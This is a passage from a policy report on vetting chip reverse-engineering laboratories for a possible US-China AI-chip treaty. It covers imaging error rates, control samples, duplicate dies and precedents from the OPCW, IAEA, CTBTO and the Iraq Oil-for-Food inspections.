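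China could remove the legal obstacle. It has already suspended some listings as part of trade deals, and it has a procedure for exceptions. Beijing Municipal Government's *China halts unreliable entity list, export controls on certain US firms* (2025) reported that when China paused its April 2025 listings for 90 days, Chinese companies could apply for permission to deal with the American firms concerned. Xinhua repeated this in November 2026. Announcement No. 10 relies on the same general rules, so a Chinese factory could presumably apply for permission to deal with TechInsights.

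Inspections would work poorly if China had to approve each sample, because it could approve harmless samples quickly and delay suspicious ones. Temporary suspensions of the ban would also be a poor basis for inspections, because the ban could return before the laboratory finished. The latest suspension lasts two months, and a full circuit extraction can take several.

A useful waiver would therefore be part of the treaty. It would name the laboratory and its subsidiaries, and cover dies, layout files, comparison samples, payments, visits by Chinese observers and replies from accused companies. It would last until the laboratory had finished every open case, so that China could not end it mid-dispute. It would also have to cover China's other sanctions laws, since officials could otherwise lift one ban and impose another. The United States would need to make the same promise about any Chinese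 laboratory.

Even then, China would have done no more than allow its factories to deal with TechInsights, and it could still dispute the company's findings. It would also have to explain why a firm it had publicly accused of helping to suppress Chinese companies was now fit to inspect them. Governments do reverse themselves when they get enough in return, but TechInsights is not valuable enough to China for it to grant the waiver without other concessions.

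Before paying for any technical trials, negotiators should ask both governments which laboratories they would exempt. If China refuses to exempt TechInsights at that stage, the treaty body still has time to look for another laboratory. Finding one would be much harder once inspectors had started taking dies.

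## How to check a laboratory's competence and honesty

Even if both governments exempt a laboratory from their sanctions, the treaty body still has to decide how much to trust its reports. A report can be wrong because the analysts lack skill or because somebody wanted a particular answer, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The treaty body can guard against both without trusting the analysts by testing them on chips it already understands, sending matching dies to a second laboratory and keeping enough material to repeat the work. How much checking it needs depends on how often good laboratories make mistakes, and there is little public evidence on that.

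### How accurate is chip imaging?

The best public test is still *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which searchers compared altered layout files with images of finished chips. According to CASA, Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the files, and the searchers did not know what he had changed or where.

Each file had ten changes to its standard cells, the small ready-made blocks, such as logic gates, from which designers assemble a circuit. In four places the file showed inactive filler where the chip had a working cell, and in six it showed the wrong kind of working cell. The searchers removed silicon from the back of each die until the cells were exposed, photographed them with a scanning electron microscope, and had software flag any cell that did not look like others with the same label.

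| Process generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 |
| All four | 3,410,580 | 37 of 40 | 517 |

Overall the searchers missed 7.5 percent of the 40 changes, but the trial was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 2 to 20 percent. The 28-nanometre result is probably more relevant to a treaty because it comes from the newest chip. The searchers missed three in ten changes on that chip, with an interval of roughly 7 to 65 percent.

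The false alarms are few compared with 3.4 million cells, but on the newest chip the software flagged about 50 unaltered cells for every real change it found. A person would have to check each flagged cell before anyone accused a government of cheating.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues re-examined the same 2023 images with new software that compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell. It found all 24 of the wrong working cells, including the three that the original searchers had missed. But on the 65-nanometre chip, the new software misidentified bright specks as connections and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, where the old software had raised six. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, because they tend to fail on different things.

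They also found a problem that neither method solves. All four chips use some pairs of cells that do different jobs but look identical or nearly identical in these images. The 28-nanometre chip was the worst, with five pairs that the new software could not tell apart at all. Dorschel and colleagues think that better microscopes would help only in part, and they expect newer generations to have more such pairs. Their prediction is based on only four chips, but if it is right, swapped cells would be harder to detect in the advanced processors a treaty would cover. Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the lookalike cells, which increased the chip's area by 0.013 percent in a 28-nanometre trial design. A treaty could require this of declared designs, so that any swap would show up.

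Twenty-eight nanometres appears to be the newest chip generation for which anyone has published a blind test on manufactured dies. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* later set attackers against defenders at seven nanometres, but both sides worked on layouts before manufacture, so the contest did not test anyone's ability to image a finished chip.

These figures don't measure error rates for the easier treaty questions. A cheat who doubles the number of arithmetic units changes a large part of the die, which an analyst should notice far more reliably than one wrong cell in a million. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for detecting such large changes, so the treaty body would have to measure it.

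Checking every cell would also be slow. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, the microscope took about 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, one microscope would need more than three years to cover a single layer of an 800-square-millimetre AI processor. Faster instruments exist and a laboratory can run several, but routine checks will have to rely on floor plans and close examination of a few regions.

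### Two laboratories and one Huawei phone chip

There is no comparable blind test of the leading commercial firms. The nearest thing to one happened by chance, when TechInsights and SemiAnalysis both took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the manufacturing process as N+3, a more compact version of SMIC's seven-nanometre technology. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis named the same process and published many of their measurements. TechInsights measured several of the same features for its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, but shares the numbers only with its customers.

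In the table, a pitch is the distance from one feature to the next one like it, and M0 is the lowest layer of metal wires.

| Feature | SemiAnalysis | TechInsights, public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Process | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+3 |
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | No figure |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | No figure |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | No figure |
| M1, M2 and M3 pitch | 38, 40 and 44 nm | No figures |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | No figure |
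| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | No figure |
| Compared with five-nanometre processes | About 18 percent less dense than TSMC's | "Significantly less scaled" |

The 18 percent comes from SemiAnalysis's comparison, which implies about 138 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's five-nanometre process. Both firms also identified SMIC's tight metal pitch as a weak point. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, expected it to reduce SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work. SemiAnalysis found that the M0 pitch was 19 percent smaller than in SMIC's previous process.

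The two laboratories agree on the few findings that can be compared. SemiAnalysis published six months after TechInsights, so its analysts could have known which answer to expect. SMIC has no official roadmap that mentions N+3, so neither firm could check the label against the maker's own description. Without TechInsights' figures, an outsider can't tell whether the two sets of measurements differ by 1 percent or by 10. A treaty body could find out for the price of two subscriptions, and it should do so before hiring either firm.

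Neither firm measured SMIC's yield, which an analyst cannot see in a finished chip, but both commented on the likely difficulty or cost of production. Their public accounts also omit the error range for each dimension and the number of dies the firms cut.

A conclusion without measurements can also mislead. Krishnamurthy called N+3 a "scaled extension" of the previous process, and Tom's Hardware took this to mean that the spacing of the fins and gates had hardly changed. SemiAnalysis later measured a gate pitch 9.5 percent smaller than that of the previous process. In a treaty dispute, each government would choose the interpretation that suited it, so the contract should require the laboratory to report its measurements along with its conclusion.

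Ahmad and Wagner are fairly open about how rough such measurements can be. Their fin dimensions come from "a handful of cuts", and they call the absolute numbers approximate. One cut meant for the graphics processor landed on a neighbouring block of memory, which looked like unusual logic until an X-ray analysis of the materials identified it. They measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nanometres on their TSMC comparison chip, made in a process where about 40 is normal, probably because that part of the chip had few wires. An error of that size would rarely lead an analyst to name the wrong process, but it could decide a case if the treaty set its limit at a particular density.

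### Testing the laboratory on chips with known contents

In a proficiency test, the laboratory knows it is being tested and presumably does its best. Inspectors of chemical weapons and nuclear material already use such tests, but no standard version exists for chips. Karadağ and colleagues list the lack of benchmarks among the main obstacles in their field.

A treaty body could use Moos's method of falsifying the paperwork instead of the chip. It would give the laboratory an ordinary AI processor with a declaration that understates the number of arithmetic blocks or misplaces one of them. This would cost almost nothing, whereas ordering a few altered chips from a leading factory would be extremely expensive. Some of the declarations should be true, because otherwise a laboratory that reported a violation every time would get a perfect score.

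The treaty body should score each kind of work separately, because a laboratory may be excellent at identifying manufacturing processes and poor at comparing a die with a layout. The test also has to be fairly large. A laboratory that makes no mistakes on 30 chips could still have a true error rate of nearly 10 percent.

Passing an announced test shows what a laboratory can do, but not what it does on an ordinary day or when someone has offered it a bribe. Control samples can reveal this because the analysts don't know which samples are controls. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory misreports 10 percent of its samples at random. The chance that at least one of 22 control samples exposes it is 1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or about 90 percent. If it misreports only 1 percent, that chance falls to about 20 percent, and the treaty body would need 230 controls to raise it to 90 percent.

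These numbers hold only if every control gives the laboratory an opportunity to lie. A laboratory that wants to protect a cheat will clear chips that break the rules and report honestly on the rest, so only controls that appear to break the rules can catch it. If half of the controls appear to follow the rules, the treaty body needs 44 controls instead of 22.

Honest laboratories also make mistakes. A careful laboratory that gets 2 percent of its samples wrong has about a 36 percent chance of failing at least one of 22 controls. One wrong answer is therefore a reason to examine the images and question the analysts, but only a pattern of errors in one direction is good evidence of cheating.

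The controls must also look like real samples to the laboratory, which is harder to achieve with chips than with powders or liquids. An analyst who recognises a chip's floor plan may remember that the model predates the treaty or has already passed an inspection, and guess that it is a control. The control is harder to spot if the false declaration is for a model that inspectors are currently sampling. But a firm with a large archive may have its own floor plan of that model, see that the declaration is wrong and guess that it is being tested. Controls should arrive in the same packaging, from the same inspectors and on the same days as real samples. Very few people should know which samples are controls, since a dishonest laboratory could learn more from a contact on the treaty body's staff than from guessing.

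Each rival government could also supply some of the controls and deposit the answers in a sealed file beforehand. A government that had tested the laboratory with its own controls would find it harder to call the laboratory incompetent after losing a case.

### Giving matching dies to two laboratories

A second laboratory can catch an error even when nobody knows the right answer. But it has to work on a separate die from the same design and lot, because delayering destroys the first die.

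Somebody has to show that the two dies match, or any disagreement between the laboratories can be blamed on a difference between the chips. The inspectors could take neighbouring dies from one wafer and seal them on the spot. Those dies may still differ, because factories sometimes make several designs on one wafer to save money. Both laboratories should therefore photograph and measure the whole die before removing anything, and then compare the pictures.

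The value of a second laboratory depends on what the treaty body does when the two disagree. Suppose, for illustration, each laboratory misses 7.5 percent of altered dies and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean ones as altered, and their errors are independent. The 7.5 percent comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, where it is a rate per altered cell, not per die. The 2 percent is an assumption.

| Rule | Altered dies missed | False alarms in 200 clean dies |
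|---|---|---|
| One laboratory works alone | 7.5% | 4 |
| A report from either laboratory is enough | 0.56% | About 8 |
| Both laboratories must report a violation | 14.4% | 0.08 |
| A third laboratory decides if the two disagree | 1.6% | 0.24 |

Counting a violation only if both laboratories report it nearly eliminates false accusations, but more cheating goes undetected than with one laboratory. If each laboratory independently missed 30 percent of violations, as the searchers did with changes on the 28-nanometre chip, 51 percent would go undetected.

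The political problems are more serious than the statistical ones. If one laboratory is Chinese and the other American, requiring both to agree on a violation lets each government protect its own factories by pressuring its own laboratory. Accepting a report from either one lets each government accuse the other whenever it likes. Sending a spare die to a third laboratory when the first two disagree avoids both problems, and in this example the third would have to examine only about eight of the 200 clean dies. But even two acceptable laboratories may be hard to find, let alone a third.

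All of this depends on the laboratories' errors being independent, and the lookalike cells show why they may not be. Two laboratories that photograph the same side of the die with similar microscopes will both miss the same swap. Suppose that 5 percent of altered dies contain a change that neither laboratory can see, and that the rest of each laboratory's 7.5 percent miss rate is due to chance. Together they then miss about 5.1 percent of altered dies, nine times the table's figure for the rule that either report is enough. In that case, a second laboratory adds little unless it works differently, for example by using other software or stripping the die from the other side.

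Both laboratories should submit sealed results before either sees the other's. Otherwise, the second may simply agree with the first, on purpose or because its analysts stop looking once they find what they expected.

### What to keep after the die is gone

The treaty body should collect enough dies from every sampled lot to allow for later disputes. Two laboratories need at least two dies each, because each will probably sacrifice one for a cross-section. The inspected state will want two for its own analysts, and a sealed reserve of two would allow one more complete examination. That makes eight dies per lot. Both rival governments should put their seals on the reserve, and neither laboratory should hold it.

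The choice of dies matters as much as the number. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which is about checking secure processors, notes that destructive imaging must be combined with a procedure called cut-and-choose. In a treaty version, the factory would declare what a lot contains, and the inspectors would then choose dies at random to destroy and accept or reject the rest based on the result. The factory must not know the choice in advance, or it could make only those dies match its declaration.

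*CRESS* (2026), a paper on the security risks of reverse engineering, points out that an analyst needs a database of known manufacturing processes to identify the one used to make a chip. A government that distrusts TechInsights will also distrust its archive, so the treaty body could build its own archive of reference dies by requiring each factory to hand over a few from every process it runs. All the treaty body's laboratories could use these dies. If a laboratory's measurements of a familiar reference die suddenly changed, it would know that something was wrong with its equipment.

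Laboratories should also hand over every original image and any corrected versions, along with the microscope settings, the position of each cut and the software. Dorschel and colleagues found the three missed changes without touching a chip because the earlier researchers had published their images and design files. When Karadağ and colleagues failed to reproduce other research, the software they had obtained ran, but the original data or the correct answers were missing. A treaty body that kept only the final report would have the same problem if it tried to recheck the findings a few years later.

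Images are of limited use if the inspected state thinks they are fake. Letting its analysts measure the same surface is a stronger safeguard. Photographing a layer usually leaves it intact, and the laboratory destroys it only to reach the next one. The work could therefore pause at agreed layers while observers from the inspected state chose some spots and operated the microscope, or watched someone else operate it. This would slow the laboratory down, and export rules might keep the observers out, but the inspected state would struggle to dispute measurements that its own people had made.

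### How a laboratory could still cheat

The crudest way for a laboratory to cheat is to image a legal die instead of the suspicious one. Raw images won't reveal the swap, because they are genuine images of the wrong chip. Inspectors can make a swap harder by photographing the sawn edges and surface marks of each die before they seal it, then having an observer compare the die with the photographs when the laboratory breaks the seal.

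A laboratory can also mislead the treaty body by leaving out results, even if every report it submits is true. It could receive ten dies, examine eight, and say that the two that looked awkward broke during preparation. Preparation does sometimes go wrong, so the excuse is believable. The laboratory could also blame dust, since one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on a 28-nanometre chip, according to CASA's account. But *Red Team vs. Blue Team* attributes errors to dust or debris in only 161 of the 3.4 million cells in the experiment, and the researchers did not use a clean room. A professional laboratory that repeatedly lost large areas would therefore need to explain why.

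The remedy is to give the laboratory less choice. The treaty body should number every die, set the order of examination at random, and choose where to cut after seeing the floor plan. The laboratory should have to return the remains of any die it spoils, and the treaty body should count these dies instead of just replacing them.

A dishonest laboratory is most dangerous when it reports nearly every sample honestly. Suppose a laboratory receives 200 real samples and 22 controls, and lies about just one. It would choose a sample that mattered, perhaps a new processor from a factory already in the news, and controls cannot catch a lie about a real sample. A perfect record on the controls could even make the lie more convincing. Even if the laboratory chose at random, it would have only about a 10 percent chance of picking a control.

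Only another examination can expose such a lie, so the treaty body should use its second laboratory for the samples with the most at stake. It should also send that laboratory some randomly chosen low-stakes samples, so that receiving a matching die does not reveal that a case is important. The first laboratory should never know which of its samples have a matching die at the second.

A laboratory under pressure may report that the result is inconclusive rather than lie about what it found. Nobody can prove that such a report is false, and the analysts may half believe it. The contract should therefore set a deadline for each sample, after which a die from the sealed reserve automatically goes to another laboratory, so that nobody has to accuse the first one of stalling.

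## How existing treaties choose and test their laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) already routinely use deadlines, control samples and second laboratories in their inspections. Each relies on laboratories in its member states, including states openly hostile to one another, and none appears to use an ordinary commercial laboratory. The OPCW's system is especially useful to study because its test results are public and one of its laboratories has been central to a dispute between governments.

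### Earning a place on the OPCW's list

The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In March 2026 it had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries for environmental samples such as soil and water, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The United States, Russia, China and India had two each, and Iran and Pakistan had one each. A separate list for biomedical samples such as blood had 18 laboratories in 14 countries in August 2024, when the OPCW last reported on it (OPCW, 2024).

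Most of the environmental laboratories belong to defence ministries or armed forces, though Finland's is part of the University of Helsinki. Two are a little closer to the private sector. The US government owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a consortium that includes the engineering company Bechtel runs it under contract. Singapore's DSO National Laboratories is a non-profit company. Any laboratory in a member state can apply, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, so the rules don't exclude businesses. But applicants need specialised facilities and years of investment, and a company would struggle to recover that cost from the small number of samples the OPCW sends.

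To join the environmental list, a laboratory needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for the analysis of chemical warfare agents. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests, with at least two As and a B in its latest three. After that, it must normally take a test every calendar year. If its grades fall below the standard, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. Four laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. The published grades suggest that these were the laboratories in Japan, Poland and Romania, and one of those in India.

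In the latest test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, laboratories had to find seven chemicals hidden in the samples. Of the 25 that took it for a grade, 12 got an A for finding and proving all seven, eight got a B for six, three got a C and two got a D (OPCW, 2026). All 11 graded laboratories that were designated and in good standing got an A, compared with one of the other 14. The 11 included two Russian, two Chinese, one Iranian and one American laboratory.

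A laboratory gets no credit for a correct answer without evidence. Hungary's army laboratory named all seven chemicals and scored zero because it did not supply enough data to support any of them. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B had also named every chemical but failed to prove one of them. According to slides published by AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency, a laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't present. The grading therefore penalizes a false positive more heavily than a missed chemical. A chip test could adopt both rules. A laboratory would earn nothing for naming the right factory without measurements to support its answer, and it would fail if it reported a violation that had not occurred.

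The laboratories take turns helping to run the tests. A South Korean military laboratory prepared the latest samples and a Spanish one reviewed the answers, and the OPCW graded both on that work. For the previous test, a Finnish institute prepared the samples and a US Army laboratory reviewed the answers, according to OPCW (2025). A rival country's army might therefore check a laboratory's answers. The OPCW's own staff oversee the process, and each participant has a code number, presumably to hide its identity from the reviewer. Participants get two weeks to comment on their results. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy before it can take another test.

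### One soil sample, from seal to report

When inspectors collect soil from a place where someone allegedly used a nerve agent, they put it in a container with a numbered seal and record everyone who handles it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state keep part of the sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own analysis.

The container then goes to the OPCW's laboratory near The Hague. Staff check the seal, divide the soil into portions and prepare two kinds of decoy from similar soil. Blanks have nothing added, and controls contain a chemical that the OPCW has added. Each portion and decoy gets a code so the analysts can't tell which is which.

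The OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories, and the Convention requires at least two for any off-site analysis. The OPCW does not disclose which ones it has used, and confidentiality agreements bind the laboratories too. Each laboratory tries to identify the chemicals by at least two different techniques, so that one faulty instrument can't produce a finding. Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a release from Britain's defence laboratory, gives the required turnaround as 15 days.

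When the results come back, the OPCW checks the decoys first. A laboratory that missed the chemical in the control may have missed others, and one that found something in the blank may have contaminated its equipment. If both laboratories pass this check and agree about the soil, the OPCW includes the result in its report, and the laboratories return any unused material. The member states see the OPCW's report but not the laboratories' full reports, which might reveal who wrote them.

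### Salisbury and the BZ dispute

Someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for an independent analysis. According to *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a commentary on the disarmament blog The Trench, two designated laboratories examined biomedical samples and two others examined environmental ones. On 12 April, the OPCW announced that the laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the agent, which belonged to a family called Novichok.

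Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly named Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory as one of the four. He said it had found BZ, a drug designed to incapacitate soldiers, and chemicals used to make it. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported his claim that BZ was part of the American and British arsenals and that Russia had never developed it. He acknowledged that Spiez had also found a Novichok agent. But according to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, he argued that BZ better matched the victims' symptoms and asked why the OPCW had left it out.

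The OPCW answered at a meeting of its executive council on 18 April. The OPCW's own laboratory had put the chemical, a BZ precursor known as 3Q, in the control sample, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). Two designated laboratories had duly reported it. The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, added that 3Q had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Russia's delegation did not accept the explanation, according to Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent*.

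The OPCW's account is much more convincing. It explains why a chemical could appear in a laboratory's results but not in the findings about Salisbury, and why two laboratories reported the same thing. The control also worked, because it showed that both laboratories could detect what the OPCW had added. But member states could not check this, since the OPCW withheld the laboratories' full reports. Spiez could not help them either, because its contract prevented it from confirming or denying even that it had taken part.

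A treaty body could prepare for this kind of dispute by listing the contents of every control sample before sending it out and giving both rival governments a sealed copy of the list. If Russia had held such a copy in 2018, it could have opened it and seen that the control contained 3Q, the BZ precursor. Russia could still have claimed that BZ itself was in the samples, but it would have had to explain why the precursor it cited was on the OPCW's list.

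A leaked control result would be even more awkward with chips, because they carry a real company's name. Suppose a treaty body tests a laboratory with an ordinary Huawei processor and a false declaration that understates its arithmetic units. The laboratory correctly reports a mismatch, and somebody leaks the report. Newspapers would report that Huawei had broken the treaty, and the treaty body would have to explain that it had written the false declaration itself as a test. Huawei would reasonably want to know about such tests in advance, at least in general terms.

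Secrecy about the laboratories was also weak. The Swiss foreign ministry had all but identified Spiez on 27 March, when it said it was waiting for results before deciding how to respond to the poisoning. In April, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it accused of trying to hack the OPCW. The German broadcaster DW reported that they had allegedly planned to go on to Spiez. US prosecutors later charged seven Russian military intelligence officers with planning cyberattacks on targets including the OPCW and Spiez, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*. How Lavrov learned what Spiez had reported is not publicly known.

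Russia rejected an unwelcome result even though it had approved the OPCW's procedures and had designated laboratories of its own. The system was still useful, because other governments no longer had to rely on Britain's word. Lavrov disputed what else was in the samples but did not deny that Spiez had found a Novichok agent. In November 2019, the OPCW's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the Convention's list of controlled chemicals. A chip treaty should probably hope for something similar. An accused government may never admit that a finding is right, but good procedure can leave it with a weak case and persuade undecided countries.

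### The IAEA's swipes and the CTBTO's air filters

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cotton cloths, which pick up particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, give each swipe a code number, screen it for radioactivity and pass it on for detailed analysis. The analysts don't know which country or plant it came from. Inspectors usually take several swipes in each place, so the IAEA can keep some in case it needs to repeat the analysis.

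The IAEA's Network of Analytical Laboratories includes about two dozen outside laboratories, run by governments, public research institutes and the European Commission. Both the United States and Russia have laboratories in the network. The IAEA buys commercial satellite images, but public laboratories analyze its samples. It does more of this analysis itself than the OPCW does, especially of the uranium and plutonium samples that inspectors take to check a plant's nuclear material accounts.

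In 2003, swipe samples from Iranian sites contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had come in on second-hand equipment from abroad. Pakistan later let the IAEA examine centrifuge parts of the same origin, and by 2005 the results largely supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. The laboratories had identified the particles correctly but could not tell from them alone how they had reached the sites. TechInsights faced the same limit when it found TSMC dies in Huawei's processors, because only TSMC's records could show who had ordered them. The Iranian case also shows that a trusted laboratory can help an accused state, which gives such states some reason to want one.

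The CTBTO's laboratories look for traces of nuclear explosions. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but the organisation already operates most of the monitoring network. Stations around the world draw air through filters and measure the radioactive particles the filters catch. If a filter contains several substances that suggest a nuclear explosion, the CTBTO has the filter divided and sends the parts to two laboratories.

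The treaty's protocol names 16 of these laboratories, each in a different country, including the United States, Russia and China. The CTBTO has to certify a laboratory before using it, and has certified most of them. They work under contract for a fee, much as a teardown firm would. Nearly all are government agencies or public institutes. Of the laboratories in all three systems, Austria's is the closest to a business. It is a limited company that sells testing services, but its parent is a research institute about half owned by the Austrian state.

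Naming laboratories in a treaty settles early on who may do the work, but it suits public institutes better than private firms because a government agency rarely changes owners. If a chip treaty named TechInsights, the firm could be sold several times and keep the same name. Under the OPCW's approach, the treaty sets the conditions and laboratories can be added or removed, which would make it easier to drop a firm after its sale to an unsuitable owner.

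| | OPCW | IAEA | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside laboratories | 29 for environmental samples, 4 of them suspended | About two dozen | 16, named in the treaty's protocol |
| Usual owners | Defence ministries and armed forces | Governments, public institutes, European Commission | Government agencies and public institutes |
| Rival states with laboratories | United States, Russia, China, Iran; India and Pakistan | United States and Russia | United States, Russia and China |
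| Commercial laboratories | None, though companies may apply | Apparently none | None, unless one counts Austria's |
| Central laboratory | Near The Hague | Seibersdorf | None for routine filter analysis |
| Cost and time of latest rebuilding | About €33.5 million; nearly six years | About €80 million; about five years | Not applicable |

### What the central laboratories cost

The OPCW has had its own laboratory since 1996. The laboratory outgrew its rented building, and in July 2017 the organisation proposed a replacement, the Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened on 12 May 2023. By the end of that month, spending on the project had reached about €30.5 million of an estimated €33.4 million, according to OPCW (2023).

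These figures are a poor guide to the price of a chip laboratory, because the OPCW moved its existing laboratory into the new building and spent only €50,000 on equipment. A chip laboratory starting from nothing would have to buy all its ion-beam tools and electron microscopes. The IAEA's rebuilding at Seibersdorf, which finished in 2015, may be a better comparison because it included new instruments as well as buildings. But the IAEA also began with an existing laboratory and trained staff.

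The OPCW took nearly six years to get its building, even though it was already an established organisation with a friendly host country and broad agreement that it needed the building. SemiAnalysis built its Oregon laboratory in about a year and a half, but it did not have to consult almost 200 governments, as the OPCW did. Work on an international chip laboratory would probably have to start well before governments sign a treaty for the laboratory to be ready when the treaty takes effect.

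Voluntary contributions paid for the OPCW's centre. More than nine-tenths of the money came from the European Union and its member states, the United States, Canada, Japan and Britain. The EU and its member states gave €16.2 million, almost half the cost, according to EEAS's *Building Resilience Against Future Chemical Weapons Threats* (2023), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service. OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology* lists $30,000 from China, less than the €35,000 from individuals, and nothing from Russia.

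That does not seem to have stopped the centre from working, but a chip treaty would give critics more to complain about. Chinese officials might see a laboratory in Geneva with American microscopes and mostly Western money as little different from TechInsights, despite its international status. The United States and China could avoid this by paying equal shares through compulsory dues, though either could then leave the laboratory short of money by paying late.

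### Would the same system work for chips?

The most useful lesson from the OPCW is that a laboratory doesn't have to be neutral to be on its list. The list includes laboratories run by the Russian defence ministry and the US Army, which are not independent of their governments. The OPCW makes them take the same tests and never relies on one laboratory alone. American and Chinese chip laboratories could work under the same rules, with each side helping to prepare the other's tests. The two governments would then not have to find an analyst they both trust, which has been the main difficulty with commercial firms.

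Hiding which laboratories examine a chip would be harder than it is for the OPCW, because there are so few of them. If the OPCW picks two of its 25 active environmental laboratories at random, each has an 8 percent chance of being chosen. If a chip treaty had only four laboratories to pick from, the chance would be 50 percent, and a government that wanted to hack or threaten the chosen ones could target all four. The treaty body might do better to announce that one laboratory from each side will examine every disputed chip. That would give up the protection of secrecy, but China could hardly dismiss a finding signed by its own laboratory.

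The IAEA codes its swipe samples so that laboratories don't know where they came from. Coding chip samples would also mostly fail to hide what they are, since analysts can often recognise a processor by its layout.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. Soil from a suspected attack contains little that companies need to protect, but samples from chemical factories can be more sensitive. OPCW inspectors can partly protect trade secrets by running their portable instrument in a restricted mode that displays only chemicals relevant to the Convention, so they can check for banned substances without seeing what else the sample contains. Software could similarly report the number of arithmetic units on a die and hide everything else. But someone would have to prepare the die, aim the microscope and check the software's output for mistakes, and that person would see the circuits. The images would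 also have to be kept for later disputes.

National laboratories make the secrecy problem worse in one respect, because they may have a duty to give a design to their government, whereas a commercial firm might leak it to a competitor. They therefore look better suited, like the commercial laboratory in Shanghai, to identifying chips already on sale than to comparing a die with a confidential design.

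It is also unclear how many national laboratories could do the work, since few have published anything on leading-edge dies. The OPCW has largely solved this problem for chemistry by making its laboratories' test grades public. Most of these laboratories are military, and they don't have to publish their research to be credible. A chip laboratory could likewise keep its methods secret if it took a common test and let the treaty body publish the result.

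Tests for chip laboratories would have to begin early. The OPCW has recently held two chemical tests a year, so a new laboratory needs at least a year to pass three in a row, and chip tests would probably take longer to prepare and mark. Early results might also be discouraging. Fewer than half of the laboratories in the latest OPCW round got an A, even after almost three decades of official tests.

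The first chip tests should be open to companies as well as national laboratories, as the OPCW's tests are in principle. If TechInsights did much better than the national laboratories, negotiators would know what they would lose by excluding it. If a Chinese or American state laboratory did as well as TechInsights, negotiators would have less reason to argue over China's ban on the company.

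## What happened when private contractors did international inspection work

Nearly all the laboratories that serve the chemical, nuclear and test-ban organisations are public, so they provide little evidence of how companies behave as international inspectors. More evidence comes from the companies that the United Nations hired to inspect Iraq's trade from 1996 to 2003, and from newer arrangements for satellite images, product security and AI chip exports. The companies seem to have done much of this work adequately, and some of the worst failures were the fault of the people who hired them.

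### Inspecting Iraq's oil and imports

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council banned most trade with Iraq. From December 1996, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil again, but buyers had to pay into a UN-controlled account, and Iraq could spend the money mainly on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The Dutch company Saybolt checked the oil as it left. Britain's Lloyd's Register checked the goods as they arrived, until the Swiss company Cotecna took over in early 1999.

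Iraq still made $1.8 billion from illegal surcharges on oil and kickbacks from suppliers, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's final report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led the inquiry.

The goods inspectors had little chance of detecting the kickbacks, because their job was to compare each cargo with the UN-approved contract and Iraq collected the money as fees for transport or after-sales service. A cargo could match its paperwork even when the deal was corrupt. A chip analyst who may only check whether a die matches its declared design would likewise have little chance of detecting cheating in the declaration itself.

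The inspectors also had no duty to report oil or goods that crossed the border outside the programme, and Iraq earned far more from smuggling than from surcharges and kickbacks. Several former Lloyd's and Cotecna inspectors told the committee that the smuggling was obvious and that they were frustrated at having no mandate to deal with it. A chip treaty could easily repeat this mistake. An analyst who opens a package to count the arithmetic blocks on its processor might notice a memory die from an undeclared factory, but may never report it if the contract covers only the processor.

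### How the UN chose its inspectors

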